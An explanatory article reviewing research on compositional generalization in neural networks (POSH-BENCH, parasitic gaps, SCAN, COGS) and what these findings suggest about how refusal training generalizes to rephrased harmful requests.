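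Large-scale pretraining also appears to help. When Yang and colleagues tested question formation, OpenAI's GPT-2, a transformer trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7%. Their own transformers, trained on at most 100 million words, scored between 52% and 61%.

### POSH-BENCH

Those scores come from POSH-BENCH, a set of tests and training corpora that Yang and colleagues built to study several poverty-of-the-stimulus cases under the same conditions. It covers four phenomena:

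- Question formation, as described above. The model has to choose between "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and "Did the man who read the book will leave?"
- Islands. In a question such as "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?", linguists say that "who" has moved to the front and left a gap after "trust". They call this wh-movement. Islands are phrases that cannot contain such a gap, which is why "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is wrong.
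- Binding. Words like "herself" normally refer to someone in the same clause, so "The boy said the girl likes herself" is correct and "The boy said the girl likes himself" is not.
- Contraction to "wanna". "When do you wanna laugh?" is fine, but nobody shortens "Who do you want to laugh?" to "Who do you wanna laugh?"

The test has nine categories with 500 sentence pairs each. A model gets a pair right if it predicts the grammatical sentence better than the ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50%. To check the test itself, the researchers asked GPT-5.4 which sentence in each pair was grammatical, and it got over 90% right in every category.

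The training corpora contain 10, 30, 50 or 100 million words. The three smaller sizes span common estimates of how much children hear by age five, and about three quarters of their text is transcribed speech. The 100-million-word corpus represents early adolescence and contains more writing. For each of the three smaller sizes, the researchers made one version without direct evidence and one with it restored at its natural rate. A program could identify direct evidence for only two of the phenomena, question formation and binding. For question formation, it removed every question whose subject contained a relative clause (about 0.2% of sentences). For binding, it removed sentences in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word like "herself" (about 0.07%). The researchers then inspected 1,000 of the remaining candidates for each phenomenon and found no missed sentences for question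 formation and six for binding.

They trained transformers, LSTMs (an older type of neural network), and 5-gram models, which predict each word from only the four before it. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right. The scores for the networks trained on these corpora are averages over three training runs.

| Phenomenon | 5-gram, 50M words, evidence removed | Transformer, 10M, removed | Transformer, 50M, removed | Transformer, 50M, restored | Transformer, 100M, unfiltered | GPT-2 |
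|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 56.9 | 55.7 | 53.8 | 54.1 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Islands | 61.4 | 68.2 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Binding | 43.1 | 52.8 | 65.1 | 62.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 74.6 | 77.7 | 84.9 | 75.2 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

Transformers trained on only 10 million words, with no direct evidence, scored above chance on all four phenomena. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that transformers can extract hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone. The binding results support this well, since the transformers improved steadily with more data while the 5-gram models stayed below chance. The average score on islands also improved with data. Transformers did well on two types of island but scored only 65% on the third, which involves relative clauses, even with 100 million words.

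The claim is hard to accept for question formation. The 5-gram model, which cannot represent the hierarchical rule, did slightly better than the transformer, so a score of 55% probably reflects short word sequences that happen to be more common in the grammatical sentences. More data from these corpora did not help, and with 100 million words the transformer's score was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

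Transformers trained on Wikipedia did a little better on question formation, at 59% to 61%. They scored higher than the models trained on child-like text at every corpus size, which contradicts the paper's summary that child-like text worked better here. Wikipedia's sentences average 23 words, against seven or eight in the child-like corpora, so more complex sentences may again have favored the hierarchical rule. But the difference in scores is small, and the two kinds of text differ in many other ways.

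Removing the direct evidence had no consistent effect. In a statistical analysis of all four phenomena together, removing it made almost no difference to transformers and made LSTMs slightly worse. On question formation, transformers did slightly better without it. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the removed questions were long and complicated, so the remaining text was easier to learn from.

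Restoring the sentences produced one of the larger changes on islands with relative clauses, a category for which they were not supposed to count as direct evidence. A transformer trained on 30 million words scored 44% without them and 61% with them. A likely reason is that the correct sentences in this category, such as "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?", are themselves questions with a relative clause in the subject, which is what the program had removed. Transformers gained less at the other two sizes, and LSTMs showed no such pattern. If this explanation is right, direct evidence for one rule can also help a model learn another, and a researcher who sorts sentences by rule in advance will miss this.

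Children progress much faster than the neural networks, although their scores are not directly comparable because they come from tasks such as asking questions or acting out sentences. On binding, children improve from 58% at about age four to 89% at six, while the transformer reaches only 73% after training on about twice as many words as a five-year-old has likely heard.

### Three added biases

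Yang and colleagues also tried giving small transformers a head start, using three methods that had each improved language learning in earlier work.

The mildest method was to train the model briefly on sequences of nested brackets before it saw any English. Every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, so the model gets practice linking items that have other material between them. A stronger method used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of each sentence, to guide the transformer's attention during training. This made the model draw more on words that were close in the grammatical structure and less on words that were only close in the sentence. The last method imitated a young child's limited memory by penalizing attention to distant words. The penalty fell by 40% after each pass through the data and had almost disappeared by the tenth.

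On three broad tests of grammar, the model guided by the parser did best, followed by the one with limited memory. On POSH-BENCH the differences were smaller and less consistent, and no method helped with every phenomenon. The parser helped with question formation and binding but not with islands, where combining brackets with limited memory worked better.

The researchers used only the 10-million-word corpus and one version of each method, so other versions might do better. But the model did not get better at islands even though the parser supplied information about grammatical structure for every training sentence. This is some evidence against the idea that a single preference for hierarchy would settle all these cases.

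### Gaps that license other gaps

Lan and colleagues tested a harder part of wh-movement. Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy had argued that networks learn islands from text, and that the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument therefore fails in this area. Lan and colleagues agreed that networks handle the simple cases, but thought the exceptions were the real test.

A gap inside an island is sometimes acceptable if there is a second gap elsewhere. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical. Removing "you" leaves a second gap after "annoy" and makes the sentence grammatical, though hard to read. Linguists call the gap after "talking to" a parasitic gap because it depends on the other one. Something similar happens in across-the-board movement, where "and" joins two phrases that each contain a gap. "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon"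 is grammatical, but filling only the second gap with "you" makes it ungrammatical.

The researchers generated thousands of such sentences and gave them to seven models. The smallest had trained on about as many words as a child hears in ten months, and the largest on more than 36,000 years' worth. The researchers compared the probability each model gave to "soon" as the next word, which leaves the gap, with that of "you", which fills it. GPT-3 gave the grammatical word the higher probability in 41% of parasitic-gap sentences and 72% of across-the-board sentences. No other model exceeded 18% on the first type or 30% on the second.

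This comparison is harsh because "annoy" nearly always has an object and "you" is a very common word. The researchers therefore added a second measure that accounts for these patterns by testing only whether the model expects a gap more strongly after "I know who" than after "I know that", where a gap would be wrong. Most scores rose, but only the two models with the most training data did convincingly well.

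A failure like this could mean that the text contains too little evidence or that the network is a poor learner. To distinguish between these explanations, Lan and colleagues added 200 artificial example sentences to a Wikipedia corpus and trained a transformer on it from scratch. The added sentences were simpler than the test sentences. For example, they used "will annoy soon" instead of "is going to annoy soon".

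| Construction and measure | Original corpus | With 200 added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, direct comparison | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, "who" against "that" | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board, direct comparison | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board, "who" against "that" | 56.7% | 97.2% |

Lan and colleagues tentatively conclude that the network could learn the pattern, but that the original text contained too little evidence for it to do so. That would support the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. But they did only one training run with the enriched text, and the resulting model still got most sentences wrong on the direct comparison.

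The 200 sentences added to the Wikipedia corpus had more effect than the natural evidence in POSH-BENCH, although they were much rarer. They make up 0.006% of the corpus's 3.3 million or so sentences. In the smallest POSH-BENCH corpus, direct evidence for question formation comes to roughly 3,000 of 1.4 million sentences, a rate more than thirty times higher. The contrast between the two results is therefore not good evidence that enriching the data works while restoring it to its natural state does not.

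The more likely explanation is that Lan and colleagues' examples resembled the test more closely. Their added sentences with gaps began with "I know who", like the test sentences with gaps, and many also ended with a verb followed directly by a word such as "soon". The restored POSH-BENCH sentences came from ordinary speech and writing, and many were probably "where" and "what" questions like Nina's, while the test used yes/no questions. The studies also measured success differently, and Lan and colleagues got their most impressive gains on the more forgiving measure, which POSH-BENCH does not use. A direct test would add the same number of examples to the same corpus while varying how closely they resemble the test sentences.

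### What nativists and empiricists conclude

Nativists hold that children are born with biases specific to language. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, restate the argument for this view based on yes/no questions. Children do not seem to consider the linear rule seriously, although what they hear arguably does little to rule it out. Almost every closely studied language also relies on hierarchical structure, which would be a strange coincidence if learners had no preference for it. Ziv and colleagues accept that networks could stand in for a learner without strong linguistic biases. If a network succeeded when trained on the words a child hears, such a learner might succeed too. They argue that current models offer no support for this possibility on the phenomena they consider.

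Empiricists hold that general learning abilities are enough to learn grammar. Futrell and Mahowald take a similar position, though they also argue that linguistic structure is real and that linguists should keep studying it. They agree that every learner needs inductive bias, but reject the assumption that this bias must be a hard limit on the grammars a learner can represent. Very large networks are flexible enough to memorize their training data, yet they often generalize better than more restricted ones. Futrell and Mahowald attribute this to a soft preference for simple solutions, which arises from the way networks train. A learner with a soft bias could represent the first-auxiliary rule and still learn the other rule instead.

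They concede that networks need far more text than children do, and that a version of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument therefore survives. But they see no evidence that built-in grammar is the main thing missing, since networks with built-in tree structures learn only somewhat more efficiently. The results for the three biases added in POSH-BENCH suggest the same.

These experiments offer evidence for both sides. The agreement and binding results undermine the claim that a learner must have either innate grammar or direct evidence. The question-formation results are better for nativists, because an ordinary transformer trained on 100 million words did not learn a rule that most five-year-olds have mastered. An empiricist can answer that the transformer had only text, whereas a child also hears intonation and can usually see what people are talking about. Adding information about meaning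 improved performance, which gives that answer some support.

### What carries over to refusal

A model can learn to handle a structure correctly without seeing an example of it. A model might therefore decline harmful requests in the past tense even if its refusal training covered only present-tense requests, provided that other training had taught it that tense does not affect harm. But a developer cannot count on this. The same transformers that learned binding from indirect evidence failed to learn question formation from it, and no one could have predicted this difference from their overall performance.

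General skill also did not reliably predict how well a model handled a particular construction. GPT-2 had far more training than any of the POSH-BENCH transformers and beat them on questions and islands, but it scored below chance on "wanna", probably because people seldom write the word. A safety-trained model could likewise fail on a type of request that is rare in its safety training, so developers have to test that type separately.

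The analogy is weaker in other respects. Most of the networks in these studies started from scratch, whereas safety training builds on pretraining. Developers can also write extra examples, and the results of adding 200 sentences to the Wikipedia corpus suggest that a small number can have a large effect on similar cases. Those sentences were too similar to the test to show whether the effect extends to dissimilar cases.

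The two rules also concern different things. The rule for English questions is about how words are arranged, and every correct sentence a child hears is an example of how English arranges them. Whether a request is harmful depends on what it means and what someone could do with the answer. A preference for hierarchical structure would not help a model learn that "sneak" and "steal" can describe the same act. A bias that helped refusal training generalize in the same way would have to concern meanings and consequences, and a model would be more likely to acquire it from pretraining than from its architecture.

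## SCAN: a new verb in familiar commands

Anyone who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns a new verb, "dax", can immediately understand "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017) built a miniature language called SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* to test whether neural networks can do the same. They wrote all of it themselves, so they knew exactly which commands a network had trained on.

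SCAN pairs commands in simplified English with the actions that carry them out. It has 13 words, six actions and 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. The command "jump opposite left after walk around left" works like this:

1. "After" joins two commands and reverses their order, so "walk around left" comes first.
2. "Around left" means turning left four times and acting after each turn, which gives LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.
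3. "Opposite left" means turning left twice and then acting, which gives LTURN LTURN JUMP.
4. The answer is the eight actions from step 2 followed by the three from step 3.

An answer counts as correct only if every action is right. The networks start without any training on English, so "jump" is as new to them as "dax".

### What each split leaves out

A split is a way of dividing the commands into a training set and a test set. Lake and Baroni tried 180 recurrent network designs. These networks read a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time. The table gives the average score of the best design on each of their splits. The around-right split and its score come from a follow-up paper, *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018).

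| Split | What training leaves out | Original score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 20% of commands | 99.8% |
| Turn left | commands that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| Jump | commands that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |
| Around right | commands with a verb followed by "around right" | 2.5% |
| Length | commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |

The random split is easy because every test command closely resembles commands in the training set. A network trained on only 4% of the commands (about 840) still got about 93% of the others right.

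In the jump split, the training set has "jump" on its own and every possible command with "walk", "run" and "look". The network learns that "jump" means JUMP, but fails on "jump twice". Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, concedes that a learner could reasonably conclude that "jump" behaves differently from other verbs. English has words like "hello", which can stand alone, but nobody says "hello around left". The jump split is therefore underdetermined, because "'twice' repeats any action" and "'twice' repeats walking, running and looking" both fit the training set.

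The around-right split meets this objection, because every word in it is familiar from many combinations. The network was trained on "jump right", "jump around left" and everything else that shows left and right to be mirror images, yet it scored 2.5%. When Loula and colleagues left out only "jump around right" and kept "around right" with the other verbs, the score was 98.4%. Examples with a single verb were nearly enough for the network to handle "around right" with the rest. The network could not work out the pattern from "around" and "right", though it could extend a pattern from one verb to another.

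Even then, the model learned gradually. Adding 64 commands with "around right" brought the score to about 70%, and the score peaked with 512. On the jump split, similarly, 8 combined commands with "jump" raised the score to 38%, and 32 raised it to 88%. A learner that had found the general rule should have needed only one or two examples.

Training shows both "turn left" and "jump" only in isolation, but "turn left" is easier for networks to use in new commands. Lake and Baroni suggested that this is because its action, LTURN, also appears in the answers to commands like "walk left". Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* by changing the meaning of "jump" to WALK. A network then scored almost perfectly on the jump split, although it still saw the word "jump" only by itself in training. Much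 of the difficulty is therefore in producing the action JUMP in longer sequences after seeing it only alone.

Networks that scored high could also fail in strange ways. In a typical run on the turn-left split, all 45 mistakes were on commands in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

### Remedies that change the network

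Lake and Baroni found a likely cause in the network's internal representations. Those of "run" and "look" were close, with a similarity of 0.73 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the closest match for "jump" scored 0.15. Nothing had led the network to treat "jump" as another verb, so what it had learned about other verbs did not carry over. Each remedy supplies an inductive bias that makes up for this.

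The most direct one is to build the symmetry between verbs into the network. In 2020 Jonathan Gordon and colleagues designed a network $f$ so that, for any swap $g$ of one verb for another,

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x).$$

Swapping verbs in a command swaps the matching actions in the network's answer. If the network gets "walk twice" right, it must also get "jump twice" right, whatever it has trained on. Mathematicians call this property equivariance. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment*, designed a version in which one training command can extend to exponentially many new ones, and it outperformed the earlier network on every split they tried. *Equi-Tuning* (2022) adds the symmetry to a pretrained network during fine-tuning. In all these cases, a person has to specify in advance which words are interchangeable.

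*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) uses a looser bias, which is to process syntax and meaning in separate channels. One channel uses the arrangement of the command to select which word each action should come from, and the other uses only that word to pick the action. As a result, the fact that "jump" appeared only by itself in training has less effect on how the network handles "jump twice".

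In *Lexicon Learning for Few-Shot Neural Sequence Modeling*, Akyürek and Andreas (2021) instead gave the network a lexicon, a table that translates single words into single actions. A separate procedure fills in the table before training, and the network learns when to use it. They compared this method with a plain LSTM, the separate channels, and GECA, a method that recombines the training data.

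| Method | Jump | Around right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 0% | 9% |
| Separate channels | 57% | 28% |
| Lexicon from word-action statistics | 95% | 2% |
| Lexicon from a strict rule | 92% | 95% |
| Recombined training data | 100% | 98% |

The separate channels' scores varied widely from run to run. The original study reported higher scores, but it had discarded runs that scored zero. The two lexicons differ only in how they pair words with actions. In the around-right split, "around" mostly appears with "left", so the statistical method wrongly paired "around" with turning left. The strict rule avoided this mistake because it pairs a word with an action only if they reliably occur together. Whether the preference for fixed word meanings succeeded therefore depended on how the lexicon handled a coincidence in the data.

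### Remedies that change the data

GECA finds phrases that appear in the same contexts and swaps one for the other elsewhere. "Walk" and "jump" both occur as complete commands, so it turns "walk twice" into "jump twice" and adds the result to the training set. Patel and colleagues object that a network trained this way has seen "jump" in combinations, so it no longer faces the original problem. That is a fair criticism of the test, though a developer who only wants the right behavior might not mind. The swaps can also be wrong, and they help less on harder splits. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that GECA scores 82% on the jump and around-right splits, but less than 52% on splits designed to make training and test combinations as different as possible.

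Patel and colleagues kept "jump" isolated but invented other verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", that worked just like "walk". They included these verbs in many commands without making the training set larger than the original. As the number of verbs grew, ordinary transformers and LSTMs went from failing the jump split to near-perfect scores, and the internal representation of "jump" moved closer to those of the other verbs. With 100 verbs, the best transformer also handled ten isolated verbs at once, scoring 94.5%.

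A plausible explanation is that a network can memorize three verbs separately, but with 100 it is easier to learn what verbs in general do. This resembles the "overhypothesis" about moral rules that Ayars and Nichols described. The distribution of examples across verbs mattered as much as the number of verbs. When a few verbs had hundreds of examples each and most had only one, the transformers struggled again.

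Meta-learning trains the network on many small languages instead of one. The meanings of the words change from one language to the next, so "jump" might mean WALK in one and LOOK in another. Memorizing them doesn't help, so the network has to learn to apply whatever meanings it has just been given. Lake introduced the approach to SCAN in 2019, and Lake and Baroni returned to it in 2023. *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) notes that their 2023 model scores highly on SCAN and has in effect learned the symmetry between verbs from the altered training examples. White and Cotterell object that the 2019 version needs specially designed training for each kind of generalization.

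### Where scores stand now

Specialized systems have solved SCAN. White and Cotterell cite a 2020 system with an added memory that scored 100% on every split. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% on the full task for a system trained on randomly generated grammars instead of SCAN commands. Plain networks trained on the original data have made less progress. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes an experiment by Dessì and Baroni in which convolutional networks, which process neighboring words together, generalized better on SCAN than recurrent networks did, but made unsystematic errors, a sign that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), small transformers scored zero on the jump split no matter how the researchers scheduled a standard penalty against memorization.

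The results for large pretrained models depend on how researchers use them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on SCAN. With supervised training, the models scored 69% and 78% on the turn-left split and 12% and 18% on the length split. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised these scores a little, to at most 79% and 23%. The best recurrent network of 2017 had scored 90% on turn-left with a tiny fraction of the parameters and no pretraining. Fu and Liu found that the supervised models tended to reuse combinations that were common in training. They did not test the jump split.

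Prompting gave a very different result. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google left a pretrained OpenAI model unchanged and showed it 14 worked examples of how to break a command into parts and translate them one by one. It scored at least 99% on every split, including length. This is a much easier test, because the model already knew what "jump twice" means in English and the researchers supplied the method. Still, it suggests that a pretrained model can have the knowledge it needs and fail to use it after fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. (SCAN has been public since 2017, so high scores from the newest models could also reflect training on the answers.)

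### When a network is guaranteed to generalize

All this leaves open what the successful remedies have in common. Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, derives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for guaranteed generalization, meaning that any model that meets it and gets every training example right will also get every test example right. The condition has three parts:

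- The steps of the network's computation match the steps of the task.
- At each step, the network's internal values distinguish everything that the task needs to distinguish.
- They distinguish nothing else.

The proof that this is sufficient follows a new command through the network. It assumes that every individual step occurred somewhere in training, even though the whole command did not. Because the network's values correspond one to one with the true values, at each step it receives exactly what it received in some training example, and so produces the same correct result. Applying this to each step in turn shows that the final answer is correct.

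For the jump split, Li analyzes a network with separate channels for syntax and meaning. During training it adds noise to the representation of each word and penalizes large values, so storing information has a cost. Recording that "jump" is grammatically different from "run" would use up information without improving any training answer. The cheapest representation that fits the data therefore gives all four verbs the same grammatical label. "Jump twice" then directs the network's attention in the same way as "run twice", and only the action changes. (The proof assumes that the network attends to one word at a time, and Li used a computer search to rule out cheaper alternatives.)

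This is a bias toward simplicity, but it works only because the designer gave the network the right structure. In a toy task with three binary inputs, Li's full model got every test case right in all 25 runs, and removing any one of the three parts reduced the score to zero.

The claim that the condition is necessary rests largely on Li's assumption that no model can be guaranteed to generalize unless training has covered the inputs to each of its steps. A network that fails the condition may still generalize, but without a guarantee. Applying the condition also requires knowing the structure of the task. SCAN's inventors wrote that structure down, but nobody has a comparable breakdown of what makes a request harmful.

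### Coverage, and tests that repeat the training set

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) examined how the choice of training and test examples affects scores. The tasks apply several functions in a row to a string of letters, for example sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels. Models train on some sequences of functions and are tested on others. "Direct" models learn only from the final answers, while "step-by-step" models also learn from the intermediate results.

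Two different sequences can amount to the same function. For example, sorting a word's letters and then removing the consonants gives the same result as removing the consonants and then sorting. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence, and it explained most of the apparent success of direct models. These models scored 4% when no test sequence was equivalent to a training sequence and 70% when every test sequence was. In another test, the researchers counted two sequences as equivalent only if they agreed on at least 95% of inputs. Direct models then scored 84% on a split with no overlap by that standard, because weaker overlaps remained.

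Step-by-step models did much better on new sequences of the same length, but their performance still depended on module coverage, which is how well training represents each function in the positions and pairings that appear in the test. Accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model as the positions in testing became less like those in training.

The jump split is an extreme failure of coverage, since "jump" never appears next to another word in training. Yet Patel and colleagues fixed it without adding any combinations containing "jump". Li's analysis explains how. "Jump twice" is new to a network that represents "jump" and "walk" as different kinds of thing, but if the network represents both as verbs, training has already covered "verb twice" thousands of times. Coverage therefore depends on how the model represents the examples, so a developer cannot fully measure it by counting words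 in the training file.

Composition equivalence also matters for tests of refusal. Suppose a model is trained to refuse "How do I steal cookies from the jar?" and then refuses "How do I take cookies from the jar without anyone knowing?" The wording is new, but the request is almost the same. The refusal is a good sign that the model recognizes paraphrases, but weak evidence about how it would treat a different harm.

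### From "jump" to refusal

A harm that appears in safety training only in plain requests is like "jump" in the jump split. For example, a training set might include refusals of requests about stealing cake written in the present tense, in the past tense and inside stories, but refusals of requests about stealing cookies written only in the present tense. Whether the model refuses "How did people steal cookies from the jar?" then depends on whether it generalizes from cake to cookies.

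The comparison with safety training has a serious limit. A SCAN network has to learn what "jump" means, what "twice" means and how they combine, all from the same training commands. Safety training starts with a model that already understands the request. A model that gives a useful answer to a question about how people stole cookies has understood the question. It has to generalize the link from that meaning to refusal, so the early failures on SCAN are not evidence that a safety-trained model will fail in the same way.

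Refusal is also closer to "turn left" than to "jump", because the model gives the same kind of response to many different requests during training. The experiment that changed "jump" to mean WALK suggests that this should help. But a model can more easily get a simple output right for the wrong reason. If it only has to choose between refusing and answering, it can do well in training by relying on the word "steal". A SCAN network can't rely on any single word in the command, because it must produce up to 48 actions in the right order.

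The SCAN experiment most similar to safety training is also by Patel and colleagues. They first trained a transformer on commands with 50 verbs, which taught it how verbs combine, and then fine-tuned it on the original SCAN training set, in which "jump" appears only alone. When they fine-tuned the whole network, it generalized very poorly on the jump split, but when they froze the main body and fine-tuned only the input and output layers, it scored almost perfectly. The network had learned the general rule in the first stage, but unrestricted fine-tuning on narrower data stopped it from applying that rule to "jump".

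Safety training could have a similar effect on what a model learned about harm in pretraining, though this evidence comes only from a small transformer trained on a made-up language. Freezing the network may not be a practical remedy for safety training. It worked for SCAN because the network only had to fit a new word into rules it already had, while safety training has to change what the model does.

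Symmetry carries over only in part. If $h$ is the rule that decides whether to refuse, a developer would like

$$h(g \cdot x) = h(x)$$

for every change $g$ that leaves the harm in a request the same. Changing the tense usually does, but swapping one verb for another often does not, and "steal cookies" and "steal second base" differ only in the object. In SCAN the four verbs are interchangeable in every command, so a network can't apply the symmetry too widely. A model that treated all requests about stealing alike would refuse the baseball question.

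Patel and colleagues' results with added verbs suggest an approach that does not require listing these symmetries. A developer could include many kinds of harm, spread the different phrasings evenly among them, and add harmless requests phrased in the same ways. If refusal works like SCAN, what the model learns about the other harms should make it better at refusing new phrasings of a harm it has seen only in plain requests. A training set with hundreds of phrasings for a few well-known harms and one for each of the rest would be more like the skewed data on which the transformers struggled.

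## COGS: familiar words in new sentence structures

SCAN has a fixed number of commands because none of its phrases can contain another phrase of the same kind. English phrases can. "The ball in the bottle" can become "the ball in the bottle on the table", and a speaker can go on adding places indefinitely. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a test that includes this kind of nesting. A network reads an English sentence and writes out its meaning in a logical notation. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the correct answer is

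`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

Each x stands for a thing or an event, and its number is the position of the matching word in the sentence, counting from zero. The agent is the one who eats, the theme is what gets eaten, and the asterisk marks "the". An answer counts as correct only if it matches this string exactly.

A small grammar generated the sentences. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalization set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of generalization, 18 lexical and three structural.

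### A hedgehog and a cake

In one of the lexical cases, the word "hedgehog" occurs in only one training sentence, as the subject. The network then has to handle sentences such as "The baby liked the hedgehog", where it is the object. The training data contains many other sentences with this structure.

One of the structural cases concerns phrases like "on the plate". In training they describe only objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". The test attaches them to subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned", for which the answer is

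`*cake(x1); *table(x4); cake.nmod.on(x1, x4) AND burn.theme(x5, x1)`

The other two structural cases test deeper nesting, one with prepositional phrases ("in the bottle on the table") and one with clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced"). The training sentences have up to two levels of nesting, and the test sentences have three to twelve.

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two kinds of LSTM from scratch. All three scored 96% to 99% on new sentences of the familiar kinds, but only 16% to 35% on the generalization set. Generalization scores also varied between runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points. A larger transformer averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of 26 points. The same data and the same design therefore led to different rules, as one would expect if the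 training set underdetermines the rule and the network has no strong bias toward any one rule.

The transformer got 31% of the hedgehog sentences right and 99% of the sentences that required turning an active verb into a passive one. On the three structural cases, no network averaged more than 2% accuracy.

The lexical scores soon rose, probably mainly because of longer training. Kim and Linzen had stopped training once performance on familiar kinds of sentences stopped improving. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) trained a similar transformer for a fixed 300 passes through the data, and it scored 81% on the same generalization set. The ordinary test could hardly have shown the benefit of longer training because scores there were already close to 100%.

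That 81% overstates how well the model generalizes, though. A network that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score 18 out of 21, or 86%.

### Parsers with built-in sentence structure

The networks above are sequence-to-sequence models, which write the answer one symbol at a time and have no built-in representation of phrases. Two groups built parsers that do represent phrases. The AM parser picks a fragment of meaning for each word and predicts a tree showing which fragment fills which slot in another. Fixed rules then combine the fragments into the meaning of the sentence. LeAR also predicts a tree and computes the meaning from it. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (Yao and Koller, 2022) compares these parsers with BART and T5, two pretrained sequence-to-sequence models. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers.

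| Model | Phrase moved to subject | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | 18 lexical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0 | 0 | 12 | 91 |
| T5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 |
| AM parser | 78 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| LeAR | 93 | 100 | 99 | 99 |

Models came to solve the lexical cases because they can fill in templates. The formula for "The baby liked the hedgehog" has the same shape as thousands of training answers. A structural case requires a formula with a new shape, and T5 tended to produce an old one instead. Given "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", it made the tray the object of "screamed", though the verb has no object in that sentence. The parsers use the same rules to assemble a noun phrase wherever it appears, so they have less trouble with subjects like this one.

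The comparison slightly favors the AM parser. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports that the parser got these scores with 100 training sentences for each rare word instead of one. With the original training set it averaged 78% overall, mostly because it mixed up words, though it still got about 90% on the structural cases. Its built-in structure helped a great deal, but its designers still had to fit it to the task by adding information about the distance between words. Without that information, it scored only 41% on nested prepositional phrases, because COGS always attaches such a phrase to the nearest noun and the parser had not learned this convention.

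To find where BART went wrong, Yao and Koller froze its internal representations and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to read off who did what to whom. When the probe's own training included some of the new structures, it got 82% to 92% of the structural sentences right, far more than a probe trained on random representations. BART had therefore represented the sentence structure but failed to use it in its answers. Even when the input included the correct grammatical tree, BART scored 0% on modified subjects and 8% or less on nesting.

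T5 did much better when the output was easier. When it had to answer questions such as "What did Noah eat?" instead of producing formulas, it scored between 95% and 100% on all three structural cases. It could answer these questions by copying part of the sentence, but shortcuts such as "the subject is everything before the verb" also work on them. A harder version used sentences such as "Oliver says that Noah discovered a boy and sleeps", where the matching tense of "says" and "sleeps" shows that Oliver is the one who sleeps. T5 answered 16% of these questions correctly and BART 37%.

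### What the notation contributed

Wu and colleagues argue that COGS penalizes models for details unrelated to meaning. They rewrote the formulas without changing their meaning and trained new networks from scratch.

The simplest change was to delete the "x" and the underscore that accompany every variable number in the data files. This raised a transformer's score from 62% to 81% on sentences whose object was a name it had seen only by itself in training. In the original training answers, "x" follows a comma about ten times as often as the most common name does, so the transformer had learned to write "x" where a name belonged.

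Variable numbers caused a more serious problem. They follow word positions, so a deeply nested sentence is long enough to need numbers the network never saw in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end, which produced long sentences and high numbers but no deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 of these added examples, ordinary networks did far better on nested phrases and clauses than the best published models of their type. Much of the earlier failure on nested sentences was therefore due to their length.

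Sentences with modified subjects are no longer than the training sentences, so length doesn't explain the failures on them. The numbering had linked phrases like "on the plate" to late positions in the sentence. Moving some objects to the front ("The box in the tent Emma was lent") and scattering the filler word "um" through the examples raised the transformer's score from 0% to 20.5%. Adding sentences like "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" raised it to 25%, or to 83% if the formula labeled "painting the spaceship" in the same way as a prepositional phrase. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the numbering was the main cause of the failures. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the leaf sentences both correct the notation and show the network that subjects can have modifiers, which is indirect evidence for the rule being tested.

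The revised benchmark, ReCOGS, drops the redundant symbols, numbers the variables at random, adds the longer examples and accepts any answer equivalent to the correct one. Models no longer score zero on anything, but modified subjects remain hard, at 13.4% for LSTMs and 4.5% for transformers. Random numbering also lowered scores, so the old notation had made the task easier in some ways and harder in others.

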